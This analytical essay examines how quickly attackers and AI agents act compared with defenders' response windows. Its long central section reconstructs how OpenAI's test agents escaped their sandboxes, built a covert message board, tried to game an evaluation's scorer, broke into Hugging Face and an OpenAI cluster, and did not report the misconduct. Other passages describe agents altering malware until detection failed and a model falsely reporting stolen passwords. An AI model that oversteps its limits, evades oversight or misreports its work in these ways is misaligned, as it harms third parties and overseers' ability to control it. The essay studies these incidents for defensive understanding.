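A worm that already had a list of vulnerable computers would need hardly any retries, because its makers would have done the searching beforehand. *The math behind Flash Worms* quotes a 2004 study in which Stuart Staniford and colleagues simulated a version of Slammer with such a list. The simulated worm reached 95% of a million vulnerable computers in 510 milliseconds.

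### How quickly a defence has to react

Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine* (2003), calculated how fast defenders would have to act to contain a worm. They borrowed a standard model of infectious disease. If *i* is the share of vulnerable computers that the worm has infected, then

d*i*/d*t* = β*i*(1 − *i*), where β = *rN* ÷ 2^32.

Here *r* is the number of addresses each infected computer probes per second, *N* is the number of vulnerable computers, and 2^32 is the number of internet addresses. While most computers are still uninfected, β is the number of new victims each infected computer finds per second. For a worm like Code Red, the researchers set *N* to 360,000 and *r* to 10, so each infected computer finds a new victim about every 20 minutes.

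One possible defence is a blacklist, which makes every other computer ignore an infected one a fixed time after it is infected. If this delay is under 20 minutes, the average infected computer is cut off before it infects another, and the outbreak dies out. With a longer delay, each infected computer infects more than one other on average, and the worm eventually reaches them all. The simulations also put the limit at 20 minutes.

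Another defence filters traffic for the worm's own code, so a single report can block every copy. Against the same worm, filtering can start up to two hours after the outbreak begins and still hold infections to 1%. Faster worms leave much less time. At 100 probes a second, blacklisting has to start within 3 minutes, or filtering within 18 minutes, to hold infections to 10%. At 1,000 probes a second, even filtering has to start within 2 minutes.

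Each copy of Slammer found about seven victims a minute. By the same reasoning, a blacklist would have had to react in about nine seconds, and filtering in roughly a minute. The sites that blocked the worm within an hour would have had to be about 60 times faster.

All these limits assume that every computer takes part. The researchers also simulated filtering by only the 100 largest network operators, which covered 99.7% of the routes between networks. Even when the operators reacted in under a second, a worm that made 100 probes a second still infected 18% of vulnerable computers within a day through the few unfiltered routes. Past a certain point, a defender gains more by filtering more routes than by reacting faster.

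Filtering also depends on the worm's code staying the same. If a worm rewrites itself for each victim, defenders need a new description for each copy, and filtering becomes no better than a blacklist. In the Code Red example, that would cut the time defenders have to respond from two hours to 20 minutes.

### Breakout times

Most intruders target particular organisations and have to find their way around inside them. Breakout time is the time an intruder takes to move from the first compromised computer to another. According to CrowdStrike (2026), criminals' average breakout time fell to 29 minutes in 2025. The company calls this a 65% increase in speed, which implies about 48 minutes in 2024. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds, and one intruder began stealing data within four minutes of getting in.

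If the alarm went off at once and an engineer started work five minutes later, she would have 24 minutes to isolate the first computer in the average case. In the fastest case, the time would run out before she started.

These numbers come from intrusions that CrowdStrike's staff tracked, presumably mostly at companies that pay for its services. The average leaves out government spies, who often move slowly to stay hidden. It also leaves out intruders stopped at the first computer, because an intruder who never breaks out has no breakout time. The average therefore measures how fast successful criminals move but doesn't measure how often criminals succeed. Because breakout times can be very long but never less than zero, a few slow intrusions could pull the average well above the typical time.

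CrowdStrike also sells fast detection, so it has a commercial interest in alarming figures. The figures may still be accurate, and the change from year to year is informative if the company's methods and mix of customers stayed about the same. The role of AI is harder to judge. CrowdStrike says AI sped up the attacks, but a criminal with a stolen password and an ordinary script might also break out in 27 seconds. CrowdStrike also found that attackers who use AI increased their operations by 89%, but that figure measures the volume of their activity rather than its speed.

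In August, CrowdStrike (2026) reported that Chinese groups had exploited critical software flaws within 24 hours of someone publishing a working demonstration. Slammer's victims, by comparison, had six months to install a patch.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group it believes the Chinese state sponsors was using its Claude model to break into technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group had told Claude that it was helping a legitimate security company run tests. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

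The report gives the length of two stages. Finding a weakness and getting in through it took Claude one to four hours, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings. Extracting and sorting the contents of a database took Claude two to six hours and the operator five to twenty minutes. The two stages add up to three to ten hours of AI work within a single attempt. The operator's minutes don't include any time Claude spent waiting for the operator to become available.

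The best-known figure from the campaign is the request rate, which Anthropic first gave as thousands of requests per second. The next day it corrected this to thousands of requests in total at the peak, often several per second. Even the corrected rate is a poor measure of the speed of any one intrusion, because it combines many agents working on different targets. If three requests a second were split evenly among 30 targets, each target would receive one every ten seconds, which is slightly slower than the rate of the agent that attacked Amazon's decoy server.

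The group targeted roughly 30 organisations and got into a handful. These were mostly parallel attempts, which help an attacker who would accept any victim. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, 30 of them give a 79% chance of at least one success. A spy who needs the files of one particular ministry still has a 5% chance, unless they can try again after failing. Anthropic doesn't say how often Claude failed against a target and tried again, or how long the retries took.

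Claude also claimed to have obtained passwords that turned out not to work, and it presented public information as important discoveries. An agent that mistakes a failure for a success has no reason to retry, and may base its next steps on a useless password. The operators had to check Claude's results, which reintroduced some of the human delay that the AI was meant to remove. Anthropic considered such false reports an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The ransomware agent that Sysdig caught the following year largely avoided the problem by testing its new login before moving on.

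Anthropic took ten days to map the campaign and banned accounts as it found them. Ten days is enough time for 24 consecutive ten-hour intrusions, though the bans must have interrupted some. The victims were less able than Anthropic to notice the whole campaign, since each could see only the activity on its own network.

### A database stolen in 69 minutes

In May 2026 Sysdig recorded a break-in that gives the timing of a single attempt in much finer detail. Clark (2026), in *AI agent at the wheel*, lists the stages:

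- **18:23:44** The attacker connects to a vulnerable server.
- **18:24:14** The attacker starts collecting passwords and keys.
- **19:26:31** Someone first uses the stolen credentials on the victim's cloud account.
- **19:30:30** The attacker logs in to a second server.
- **19:32:23** The last of eight short sessions copies an internal database.

Clark concludes that a language model was writing the commands as it went, at least in the last stage. One clue was that the commands included a note in Chinese meaning "See what else we can do". A fixed script would not need such a note, and a person could hardly have typed at that pace from several internet addresses at once.

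He describes the whole intrusion as taking less than an hour, but his timestamps cover almost 69 minutes. By his account, 48 of those minutes were a pause between the end of the first session and the first use of the stolen credentials. He suggests that the attacker was then moving the credentials from one set of tools to another. The active stages took about 21 minutes in total, and the last one took 113 seconds. An agent that completed the active stages ten times as fast would still have needed about 50 minutes if the pause had stayed the same.

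The pause was also the defenders' best opportunity, because if they had noticed the first break-in, they would have had 48 minutes to cancel the stolen credentials. Once the attacker started using the credentials, they had less than six minutes left.

This attempt succeeded the first time, so its timings don't show how soon the agent would have tried again after a failure. In the ransomware attack that Clark described in July, 31 seconds passed between the failed login and the corrected account. The agent in that attack also gave up on one way in as soon as an error message showed that it couldn't work, and when a command to delete a database failed, it changed the command to deal with the cause.

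The same agent's quick corrections all followed visible failures, but it missed a mistake that caused no failure it could see. It encrypted the victim's data with a key that it displayed once and never saved, so the victim could not have recovered the data by paying. Criminals who want future victims to pay have good reason to avoid this mistake.

### Later operations

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attacks that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable cases, so they are probably faster and more ambitious than most.

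In one of them, a Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. That averages a little over three hours per company, though each attack could have taken longer if some overlapped. The criminal had found a method that worked against one company and repeated it against the others with small changes. The stated goal was to get access to a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't released, but more than a dozen different approaches to that goal all failed.

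Other criminals, linked to a group called ShinyHunters, went from one credential stolen from a developer to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. That is longer than CrowdStrike's average breakout time, but it covers much more of the intrusion, so comparing the two can't show whether AI made the attackers faster.

A Chinese-speaking group that targeted around 50 organisations also ran agents that searched for unknown flaws in security products. The agents tested their attacks on the group's own copies of the products, kept records between sessions and continued working while their operators were away. One search found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. No victim could notice the attacks that failed in these tests, and these failures may well have outnumbered the group's failures on real networks.

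A group that Anthropic links to Russian intelligence had AI agents monitor whether a security product detected its malware. When it did, the agents altered the malware and retested it until the product no longer detected it. Each detection therefore prompted another attempt, which weakens the kind of filtering that worked so well in the worm simulations. Anthropic says such attackers could "at least in theory" get past new detection methods faster than defenders can develop them, but it gives no times for either side.

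Stopping the misuse of an AI model can take much longer than any of these attacks. ShinyHunters used one company's stolen access to Claude for about three weeks, and an activist ran a hacking campaign for a month on stolen access. To the AI provider, this activity appeared to come from the customers whose keys had been stolen.

Reports from other organisations give fewer timings. *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes a case from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, in which agents helped an attacker do weeks of work in under ten hours. The ten hours were measured, but the figure of weeks is presumably an estimate of how long people would have needed. *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (The Hacker News, 2026) gives the number of agents, which indicates how much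 work could run at once but not how fast it ran.

Success rates vary widely between reports, partly because of how people learn about attacks. Four of Switzerland's first five confirmed attacks with AI agents succeeded, two of them against operators of critical infrastructure, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). The Chinese espionage group succeeded against only a handful of its 30 targets. A government is much more likely to hear about a break-in than a failed attempt, whereas Anthropic could see both in its own records.

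Speed can also make an attack easier to notice. In November 2026, Google reported that Russian-speaking hackers had carried out what it called the first fully automated AI cyberattack. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that their tools gave up stealth for speed and left noisy traces. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) notes that the system needed no human input but targeted flaws that already had patches. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) also found that agents relied on standard tools and left distinctive traces. Such attacks may make more attempts per hour but be noticed sooner.

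### Which speeds the figures measure

Three different quantities appear in these cases, and most reports give only one or two of them:

| Case | Time within one attempt | Time between attempts | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer, 2003 | One packet, with no wait for a result | About 0.25 milliseconds for each copy | Random addresses across the internet |
| CrowdStrike's criminal cases, 2025 | 29 minutes on average to reach a second computer | Not given | Not given |
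| Espionage campaign, 2025 | 3 to 10 hours of AI work for two stages | Not given | About 30, many in parallel |
| Database theft, May 2026 | 69 minutes, including a 48-minute pause | No retry described | One |
| Ransomware attack, reported in July 2026 | 12 seconds for the first login attempt | 31 seconds from the failed login to the fix | One main target |
| Attacks on AI companies, reported in September 2026 | Not given | Not given | About 30 in four days |

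Most rows lack the time between attempts because investigators usually start from a successful break-in and work backwards. A failed attempt may leave only a log line that nobody connects with the later success. Dwell time also leaves out failed break-ins. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face left a much fuller record, with thousands of logged actions.

The number of possible attempts also depends on what the attacker is repeating. If a company notices an intrusion after four and a half hours, as David Kennedy's client did, an agent that needs 69 minutes for a complete theft has time for three attempts. An agent that is only trying to repair a login, and takes 42 seconds per try as the ransomware agent did, has time for 385, though few companies would let an account fail that many times without locking it.

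## OpenAI's agents and the attack on Hugging Face, May to July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of the AI hosting company Hugging Face. The incident left an unusually full record of failed attempts, including a clear case of agents trying again after being blocked. OpenAI closed the routes the agents had been using, but agents had found new ones about a day after it restarted its evaluations. An agent first tried to reach the internet without permission on 8 May, and OpenAI began containing the activity on 20 July. OpenAI's staff had noticed something wrong three times before the break-in.

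Three investigations cover these events. OpenAI's technical report describes the agents and the company's response. Hugging Face reconstructed the intrusion from its side. Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions. METR had no mandate to assess OpenAI's handling of the incident, so OpenAI is the only source for what its staff knew and when.

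The METR team had far more text than people could read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, even though agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. The team found errors in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them. The team's transcripts cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board between 7 and 13 July, but only one transcript dates from before 6 July.

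### How isolated agents found one another

Most of the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent has to exploit a particular software flaw and bring back a hidden string of text, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI put each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access. The agents could install software through Artifactory, JFrog's package store. They shared a copy that OpenAI ran, and that copy could reach the internet.

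The first known attempt came in a training run that had nothing to do with hacking. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it couldn't reach. OpenAI hadn't meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried and failed to get online through Artifactory, but happened to leave a file there. Four days later another agent that was also missing a file left a note in Artifactory asking for it. Other agents found the notes and added their own, and began using Artifactory as a message board.

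By 26 May, 18 days after the first failure, agents had reached the internet through Artifactory, partly by using information from the board. OpenAI does not say how many other tries the agents made in between, so the attempt time is unknown.

### What the agents did and what people did

| Date in 2026 | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | One tries to reach the internet and fails | No known response |
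| 12–13 May | Several start leaving notes in Artifactory | No known response |
| 26 May | Some reach the internet | Around this time, an OpenAI team sees an agent using the board and others going online without permission |
| 26–27 June | They gain administrator rights over Artifactory | An alert on 27 June leads staff to the evaluation, which they allow to continue |
| 4–6 July | Their heavy use crashes Artifactory | Staff take it offline, revoke the agents' access, block the known flaws and rebuild it |
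| 7–8 July | New agents set up another board and get online | OpenAI restarts its hacking evaluations on 7 July |
| 10 July | They find working Hugging Face logins on the internet | No known response |
| 11–12 July | They break into Hugging Face and spread | Hugging Face's systems register signs of the intrusion, but nobody responds urgently |
| 13 July | They lose access to Hugging Face | Hugging Face locks them out |
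| 13–18 July | They turn back to OpenAI's own research systems | Hugging Face announces the break-in on 16 July |
| 19–20 July | They gain administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert on 19 July leads OpenAI to stop the evaluation and, on 20 July, to connect it with the break-in |

Containment came 23 days after the 27 June alert and 12 days after the new message board on 8 July. The restart of the evaluations and the new board were only about one day apart.

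OpenAI interrupted the activity between 5 and 7 July, so the 23 days were not one continuous response window. Not everything stopped on 20 July, either. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the main model's family, but it then found another version still running and shut that down on 29 July.

### How staff read the warnings

On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted responders to scanning inside the research network, which they traced to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route into the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the on-call staff then decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. OpenAI does not give their reasons, but they may have thought the agents' hacking was part of the test, since the evaluation was designed to test hacking.

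Staff acted on 5 July, after the agents had crashed Artifactory. They found that someone had taken over its administration, and they took it offline that day. But the leaders of this response didn't know about the message board or understand its importance, even though the June responders had identified it eight days earlier and another team had seen it in May. They repaired a security flaw in Artifactory without dealing with the agents' tendency to look for such flaws, which in Boyd's terms was a failure of orientation.

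OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current monitoring, which reads the agents' written reasoning, would have paged staff more than a day before the break-in. That would have helped only if staff had then stopped the agents. The June alert, two weeks before the break-in, made no difference.

OpenAI has since changed its rules so that, for the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An agent could make ten three-minute attempts in that time, compared with 11,040 in 23 days. The rule might still have failed in June, because the staff understood what the agents were doing and judged it acceptable.

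### A new channel within a day

The first agents in METR's records started at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. By 17:00 the next day, 20 hours later, some of them were exchanging messages again. At about 23:00, an agent set up what became the main board. METR estimated many of these times from clock readings in the transcripts. The estimates were usually accurate to within minutes but occasionally wrong by hours.

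The agents tried again after humans had responded, and they succeeded. OpenAI had erased the old notes and closed the known routes, so the earlier method would not have worked again. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the agents rebuilt the board by a completely different mechanism. They also found another way through Artifactory to the internet.

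The agents do not seem to have known that they were retrying. The agent that started the main message board did not know about a smaller one that others had started a few hours earlier. But OpenAI had trained the model behind most of the attack during the weeks when agents had a message board and internet access. In a later review, OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating and for probing the systems around them. Erasing the board deleted the agents' notes but did not remove those habits from the model.

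OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which also made a rediscovery more likely. If 20,000 agents each have a one in 10,000 chance of finding a new way to communicate, two will succeed on average, and there is an 86% chance that at least one will. People who close a route after a single agent has found it may underestimate how soon another agent will find the next.

### From the message board to Hugging Face

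Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The board also allowed work to continue after the agent that started it had stopped. About ten hours in, the agent that created the board was running short of budget and passed its notes to an agent that had just joined, which had the same task and much more budget left. The new agent later assigned work to hundreds of others.

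Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without exploiting the software. They could have submitted those flags and passed, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check whether they had used the intended flaw. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would check.

Submitting an answer ended an agent's run, so each agent had only one attempt at a good score. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to learn about the scorer before using it, and that search led to the attack on Hugging Face. METR's analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. OpenAI says this work did not improve the agents' scores.

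On the morning of 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face logins that people had exposed on the internet, and posted them to the board. (METR mentions two logins, while OpenAI counts 14.) Nineteen hours later, at about 04:40 on 11 July, the same agent read private data from a Hugging Face server. Another agent did the same and posted instructions, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in.

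That afternoon the agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's machines. METR puts the start at about 16:00, but OpenAI quotes an agent's own reasoning that puts it at 17:24, which is probably more accurate. In under 13 hours the agents went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator access to several clusters of servers. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives some of the stages: control of a whole machine by 19:53, a connection to the company's private network at 21:23, and administrator access to several clusters at 22:43.

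At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at once, including all eleven that METR's analysis ranked as the main coordinators. METR suspects that some outside process ended their runs but doesn't know which. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, after the main coordinators had already stopped.

### Why Hugging Face's alert brought no urgent response

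Hugging Face uses a language model to sort through its security signals, and this system flagged the break-in. But the agents had got in on a Saturday, and evidently no responder was paged within minutes that weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists as an improvement that a serious signal now "pages a responder in minutes, any day of the week".

The signals also didn't look serious enough to raise an effective alarm. In *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, skybrian quotes the company's engineers, who had to connect thousands of minor events across several systems, with the successful path hidden among the failures. According to noze's summary, several layers of the company's defences detected something, but the priority of the alerts did not rise as it should have. Rob Lee of SANS, a security training organisation, helped write a post-mortem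 that the Hugging Face response team reviewed. He explains that the early probes each fell below the threshold for escalation.

When people started to investigate, the leading commercial AI models refused their requests because the models' safeguards couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model that it could run itself, and finished the analysis in hours. The company says this would usually take days.

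The agents gave no warning either, though many recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to take part. METR searched all its transcripts for agents that considered reporting the misconduct to a human. It found between three and six, and none of them reported it.

### One agent or hundreds

Early accounts describe a single attacker. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI agent goes rogue and hacks popular AI community*, relaying a Reuters report, describes one agent trying to escape on about 9 July. In Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the summary of Hugging Face's report also refers throughout to "the agent", which was trying to cheat on its evaluation.

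METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main board, of which about 700 joined the attack. Around 95% of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's count is more reliable than Hugging Face's account because METR could trace almost every message it sampled to the agent that wrote it. To Hugging Face, the agents could easily look like one attacker, because they shared tools, stolen logins and an outside computer that they used as a base. Hugging Face was struck that "the agent" rebuilt its tools and carried on even though each new sandbox started from scratch. Often this was probably a different agent that had read the others' notes.

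Most of the disagreements over dates arise because the sources are dating different events. Hugging Face's log begins at 02:28 UTC on 9 July, which was still the evening of 8 July in California. The agents were already using their outside base by then. OpenAI dates the renewed internet access to 8 July. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that Hugging Face corrected its wording on the attack's length. The whole recorded campaign lasted about four and a half days, and the agents were inside Hugging Face for about two and a half of them.

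Identifying the attacker took another week. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI realized it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen logins and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

### Fewer than three recorded actions a minute

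Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions. They took place over four and a half days, at an average of 2.7 a minute, or one every 22 seconds. On the busiest day, 11 July, the average was 5.3 a minute. The agent that attacked Amazon's decoy server performed about 7.4 actions a minute by itself. At that rate, it could have performed all 17,600 in 40 hours.

The agents must have taken far more than the 17,600 actions Hugging Face recovered, which come to only 25 for each of 700 agents. Hugging Face recovered these mainly from logs on the agents' outside base, so it missed most of their work elsewhere. The agents also sent over 70,000 messages and files on the main board in about five days, or nearly ten a minute. Nobody has published the true number of actions.

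The number of attempts is harder still to establish. Hugging Face grouped the actions into about 6,280 clusters. If each cluster were one attempt, the agents would have made about one a minute, but a cluster may be only one step in an attempt. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed. According to Dubach, Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 operations aimed at stored passwords and keys, but the agents opened one record that held 136 keys. Many of the failures hardly set the agents back, and they could return to an earlier lead.

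### A test with the safeguards reduced

These agents were more likely to attack than the ones OpenAI sells. The company had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking to measure what the models could do. It had also trained the main research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. In OpenAI's tests after the incident, running the models with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could reduce their tendency to attack surrounding systems more than a hundredfold. A hundredfold drop would reduce the 700 attackers to seven, who might never have found one another.

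The agents sought logins and administrator rights to get a better test score. METR found that they often tried to get past automatic security checks but rarely seemed to consider hiding from people. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, told Fortune that whenever the attacker sent a destructive command to a cloud service, it asked the service only to simulate the result. An AI trying to gain power or avoid being shut down might have drawn less attention, and people might then have taken longer than 23 days to stop it. But to stay hidden, it might have had to make far fewer attempts, since crashing a shared server with its traffic would have exposed it.

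### How much the agents' speed mattered

The agents had as much time as they did mostly because people were slow to interpret what was happening. They achieved most of what they did in that time because there were many of them, they kept trying and they shared what they learned, while how fast each agent worked mattered less.

Much of the persistence came from tasks that the agents may have had no legitimate way to solve. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to end up on the board. A person might have given up on such a task and reported it as broken, but these agents rarely gave up, and they looked for ways around it.

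The agents shared what they learned, so some failures helped the whole group. On 9 July an agent reported that its virtual computer had crashed and restarted. Others hoped that a restart could give them an easier target, and one agent volunteered to cause a restart deliberately. That agent never came back, and within about ten minutes the others were warning against repeating the experiment. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, however long it ran, because some experiments risked destroying the agent that tried them.

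The group also wasted much effort. Agents overwrote one another's work and spread mistaken theories about what caused the restarts. Their shared belief about the scorer kept them from using the answers they already had. One agent announced a risky plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to object before going ahead. METR couldn't determine how much the coordination helped overall.

Speed mattered most on the weekend of 11 and 12 July, when the agents spread through Hugging Face before anyone responded. Even then, the main stages came an hour or more apart. Skilled people can move that quickly: CrowdStrike's average breakout time is 29 minutes. Hugging Face's engineers think a capable human attacker could have found and exploited the same flaws. The agents' advantage was that they could follow many leads at once, day and night, without a large team of experts.

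The agents took about three days to get from their first messages on 8 July to running commands at Hugging Face. At half the speed, they would have needed six days, still finishing five days before OpenAI's alert. But the main coordinators stopped running eight hours after the agents got in, so at half speed the agents would have lost them before getting in and might never have succeeded.

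## How waiting on the physical world limits the count

The agents that broke into Hugging Face did all their work on computers, so they never had to wait for a delivery, a laboratory result or a builder. Many other harmful aims would involve such waits, and faster thinking doesn't shorten them.

Suppose each attempt takes an AI two hours of thinking, followed by 48 hours of waiting for a part to arrive. Thinking makes up 4% of that time, so by Amdahl's law no increase in thinking speed can shorten the attempt by more than 4%. Suppose also that the response window is 12 days, which is how long OpenAI took to begin containing its agents after they set up their new message board. In that time, a person who needed a week to plan each attempt could make one, the AI could make five, and an AI that thought instantly could make six. Making the AI faster therefore adds little compared with replacing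 the person with an AI.

### How long physical steps take

The last column of this table shows how many times each step could be repeated back to back in 12 days.

| Step | Time | Number in 12 days |
|---|---|---|
| Network request to the far side of the Earth and back | 0.2 seconds | 5.2 million |
| Conversation that changes someone's mind | 8.4 minutes | 2,057 |
| Ordinary American bank transfer | 1 banking day | 8 |
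| Parcel | 2 to 5 days | 2 to 6 |
| Round of laboratory work with living cells | Days to weeks | 4 at three days each, none at two weeks |
| Batch of chips | 12 weeks to over 6 months | None |
| New chip factory | 682 days | None |

Signals travel through glass fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a round trip to the far side of the Earth, about 40,000 kilometres, takes a minimum of about 0.2 seconds. Real cables take less direct routes, which adds time.

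The conversation time comes from a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, in which people talked with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. The conversations lasted 8.4 minutes on average and reduced belief in the theory by about 20%. Getting a stranger to do something risky would probably take longer, and the AI would first have to find someone willing to talk.

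Nacha, which sets the rules for ordinary American bank transfers, says that about 80% of them settle within one banking day. At one banking day each, only eight transfers could be made one after another in the 12 days from 8 to 20 July 2026, because of the weekends. American banks have been able to offer instant payments that settle in seconds since 2017, so an AI could avoid most of this wait by choosing a bank that offers them. It has fewer ways to speed up parcels. The US Postal Service advertises two to five days for its standard parcel service, and a courier can deliver faster only over short distances or at a much higher price.

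Waiting times vary most in laboratory work. Amodei says in *Machines of Loving Grace* that growing cells or waiting for a chemical reaction can take days or even weeks, with no obvious way to speed it up. Experiments on animals can take months.

Chips take even longer to make. ECIA, a trade association for electronic components, says manufacturing takes 12 weeks on average and more than six months for complicated designs. Final assembly and testing can add four to eight weeks. TrendForce cites a study of 635 chip plants by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which found that plants took an average of 682 days worldwide to go from breaking ground to starting production, with averages of 584 days in Japan and 736 in the United States.

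Human rules cause some of these delays. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* reports an engineering company's estimate that a chip factory takes about 19 months to build in Taiwan and 38 in the United States. The company blames slow American permits and builders who don't work around the clock. CSET's *No Permits No Fabs* urges the government to speed up permits. A government could shorten this wait considerably, but the remaining year and a half would be 45 times longer than the response window.

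When each step must finish before the next can start, the waiting times add up. An attempt that needed a one-day bank transfer, a two-day parcel delivery and then three days of laboratory work would take at least six days. The AI could fit two such attempts into the window, so it would get one retry.

### Signal delay and the size of bodies

A mind running 1,000 times faster than a human one would experience a signal's 0.2-second round trip to the far side of the Earth as 3 minutes and 20 seconds. A current model that writes 750 tokens a second could produce 150 tokens, or a long paragraph, while it waited.

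Signal delay hardly affects the number of attempts today, because most tools are much slower than the network. In the earlier example, it would add 8 seconds to a 40-step attempt that takes more than 8 minutes. But for an agent that wrote 100,000 tokens a second and used tools that responded in a tenth of a second, the same 8 seconds would lengthen each attempt from 4.8 seconds to 12.8 and cut the daily total from 18,000 attempts to 6,750. The agent could avoid most of that loss by renting a server near its target.

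Agents that need to work together have a harder problem, because they can't be close both to one another and to targets in different countries. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson imagines a society of fast brain emulations. He calculates that emulations running at 1,000 times human speed have to be within 15 kilometres of one another to meet comfortably in virtual reality. Light covers the 30-kilometre round trip in a ten-thousandth of a second, which would seem to them like a tenth of a second.

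The faster an AI thought, the longer signals across the Earth would seem to take. *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space* points out that light could circle the planet in 2/15 of a second. A mind a million times faster than a human one would experience that as about 37 hours. Copies on different continents could share results, but each would have time to do a lot of work before it heard from the others.

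Bodies move more slowly than signals. Hanson argues that a faster mind would find a proportionally smaller body natural to control. If two limbs have the same top speed, one a tenth as long can finish a swing in a tenth of the time. A mind running at 1,000 times human speed would suit a body about a millimetre tall. The earlier *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) gives an example of a body 7 millimetres tall that moves about 260 times as fast as a human one. It uses about 16 watts, so it would glow in air, and its owner might prefer to live underwater to keep cool.

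An AI that thought a thousand times faster than a human would experience a full-sized robot arm's one-second reach across a bench as lasting nearly 17 minutes. A millimetre-tall robot could move much faster, but it couldn't lift a crate or drive a lorry, and it wouldn't make the cells in a dish divide any faster. For now, the machines that an AI might take over are built for human-sized jobs.

Hanson also suggested in 1994 that very fast minds might not be worth their cost while most physical processes ran at a human pace. The same applies to an AI waiting for a part, since paying six times the standard price for faster output would save it at most two hours out of 50.

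### The case that the world sets the pace

Amodei lists five limits on what intelligence can achieve by itself: the speed of the outside world, lack of data, the complexity of some systems, human constraints such as laws, and the laws of physics. He expects even very fast AI to run into all of them. Science often needs many experiments, each building on the last, so a large project may have a minimum length that no amount of intelligence can reduce.

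Two of these limits also make retries less useful. An AI that can collect only a little noisy data from a failed attempt may not learn why the attempt failed. In a chaotic system, it could understand a failed attempt completely and still be unable to predict the outcome of the next one.

Amodei was writing mainly about AI that cures diseases and helps the economy grow. A harmful AI could ignore permits and safety trials, so human constraints would slow it much less, but the other four limits would still apply.

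He also rejects the idea that greater intelligence would achieve little when the physical world is slow. CRISPR, a method of editing genes, is based on a bacterial immune system that scientists had known about since the 1980s, but by his account people took another 25 years to realise they could use it for editing. Slow experiments don't explain most of that delay, and a cleverer researcher might have seen the use sooner. In slow fields, intelligence may therefore help most by making each attempt better. Six independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, have a 26% chance of at least one success, while two attempts with a 50% chance each have a 75% chance.

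One commenter in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, an online discussion of Amodei's essay, doubts that anyone can be confident there is no way to speed up or get around most of the bottlenecks Amodei describes. This objection is reasonable over decades, and Amodei himself expects AI to find ways around many of them in time, for instance by replacing animal experiments with tests on cells. But within 12 days, an AI would mostly have to use methods that already worked.

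The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world much more slowly than Amodei does. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that its largest economic and social effects will take decades. Researchers have to invent a method, companies have to turn it into products, and other people have to adopt those products and change how they work, and each stage has its own speed limit. They still held this view in November 2026, when they wrote with Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the speed of human and organisational change would limit the pace more than progress in AI would.

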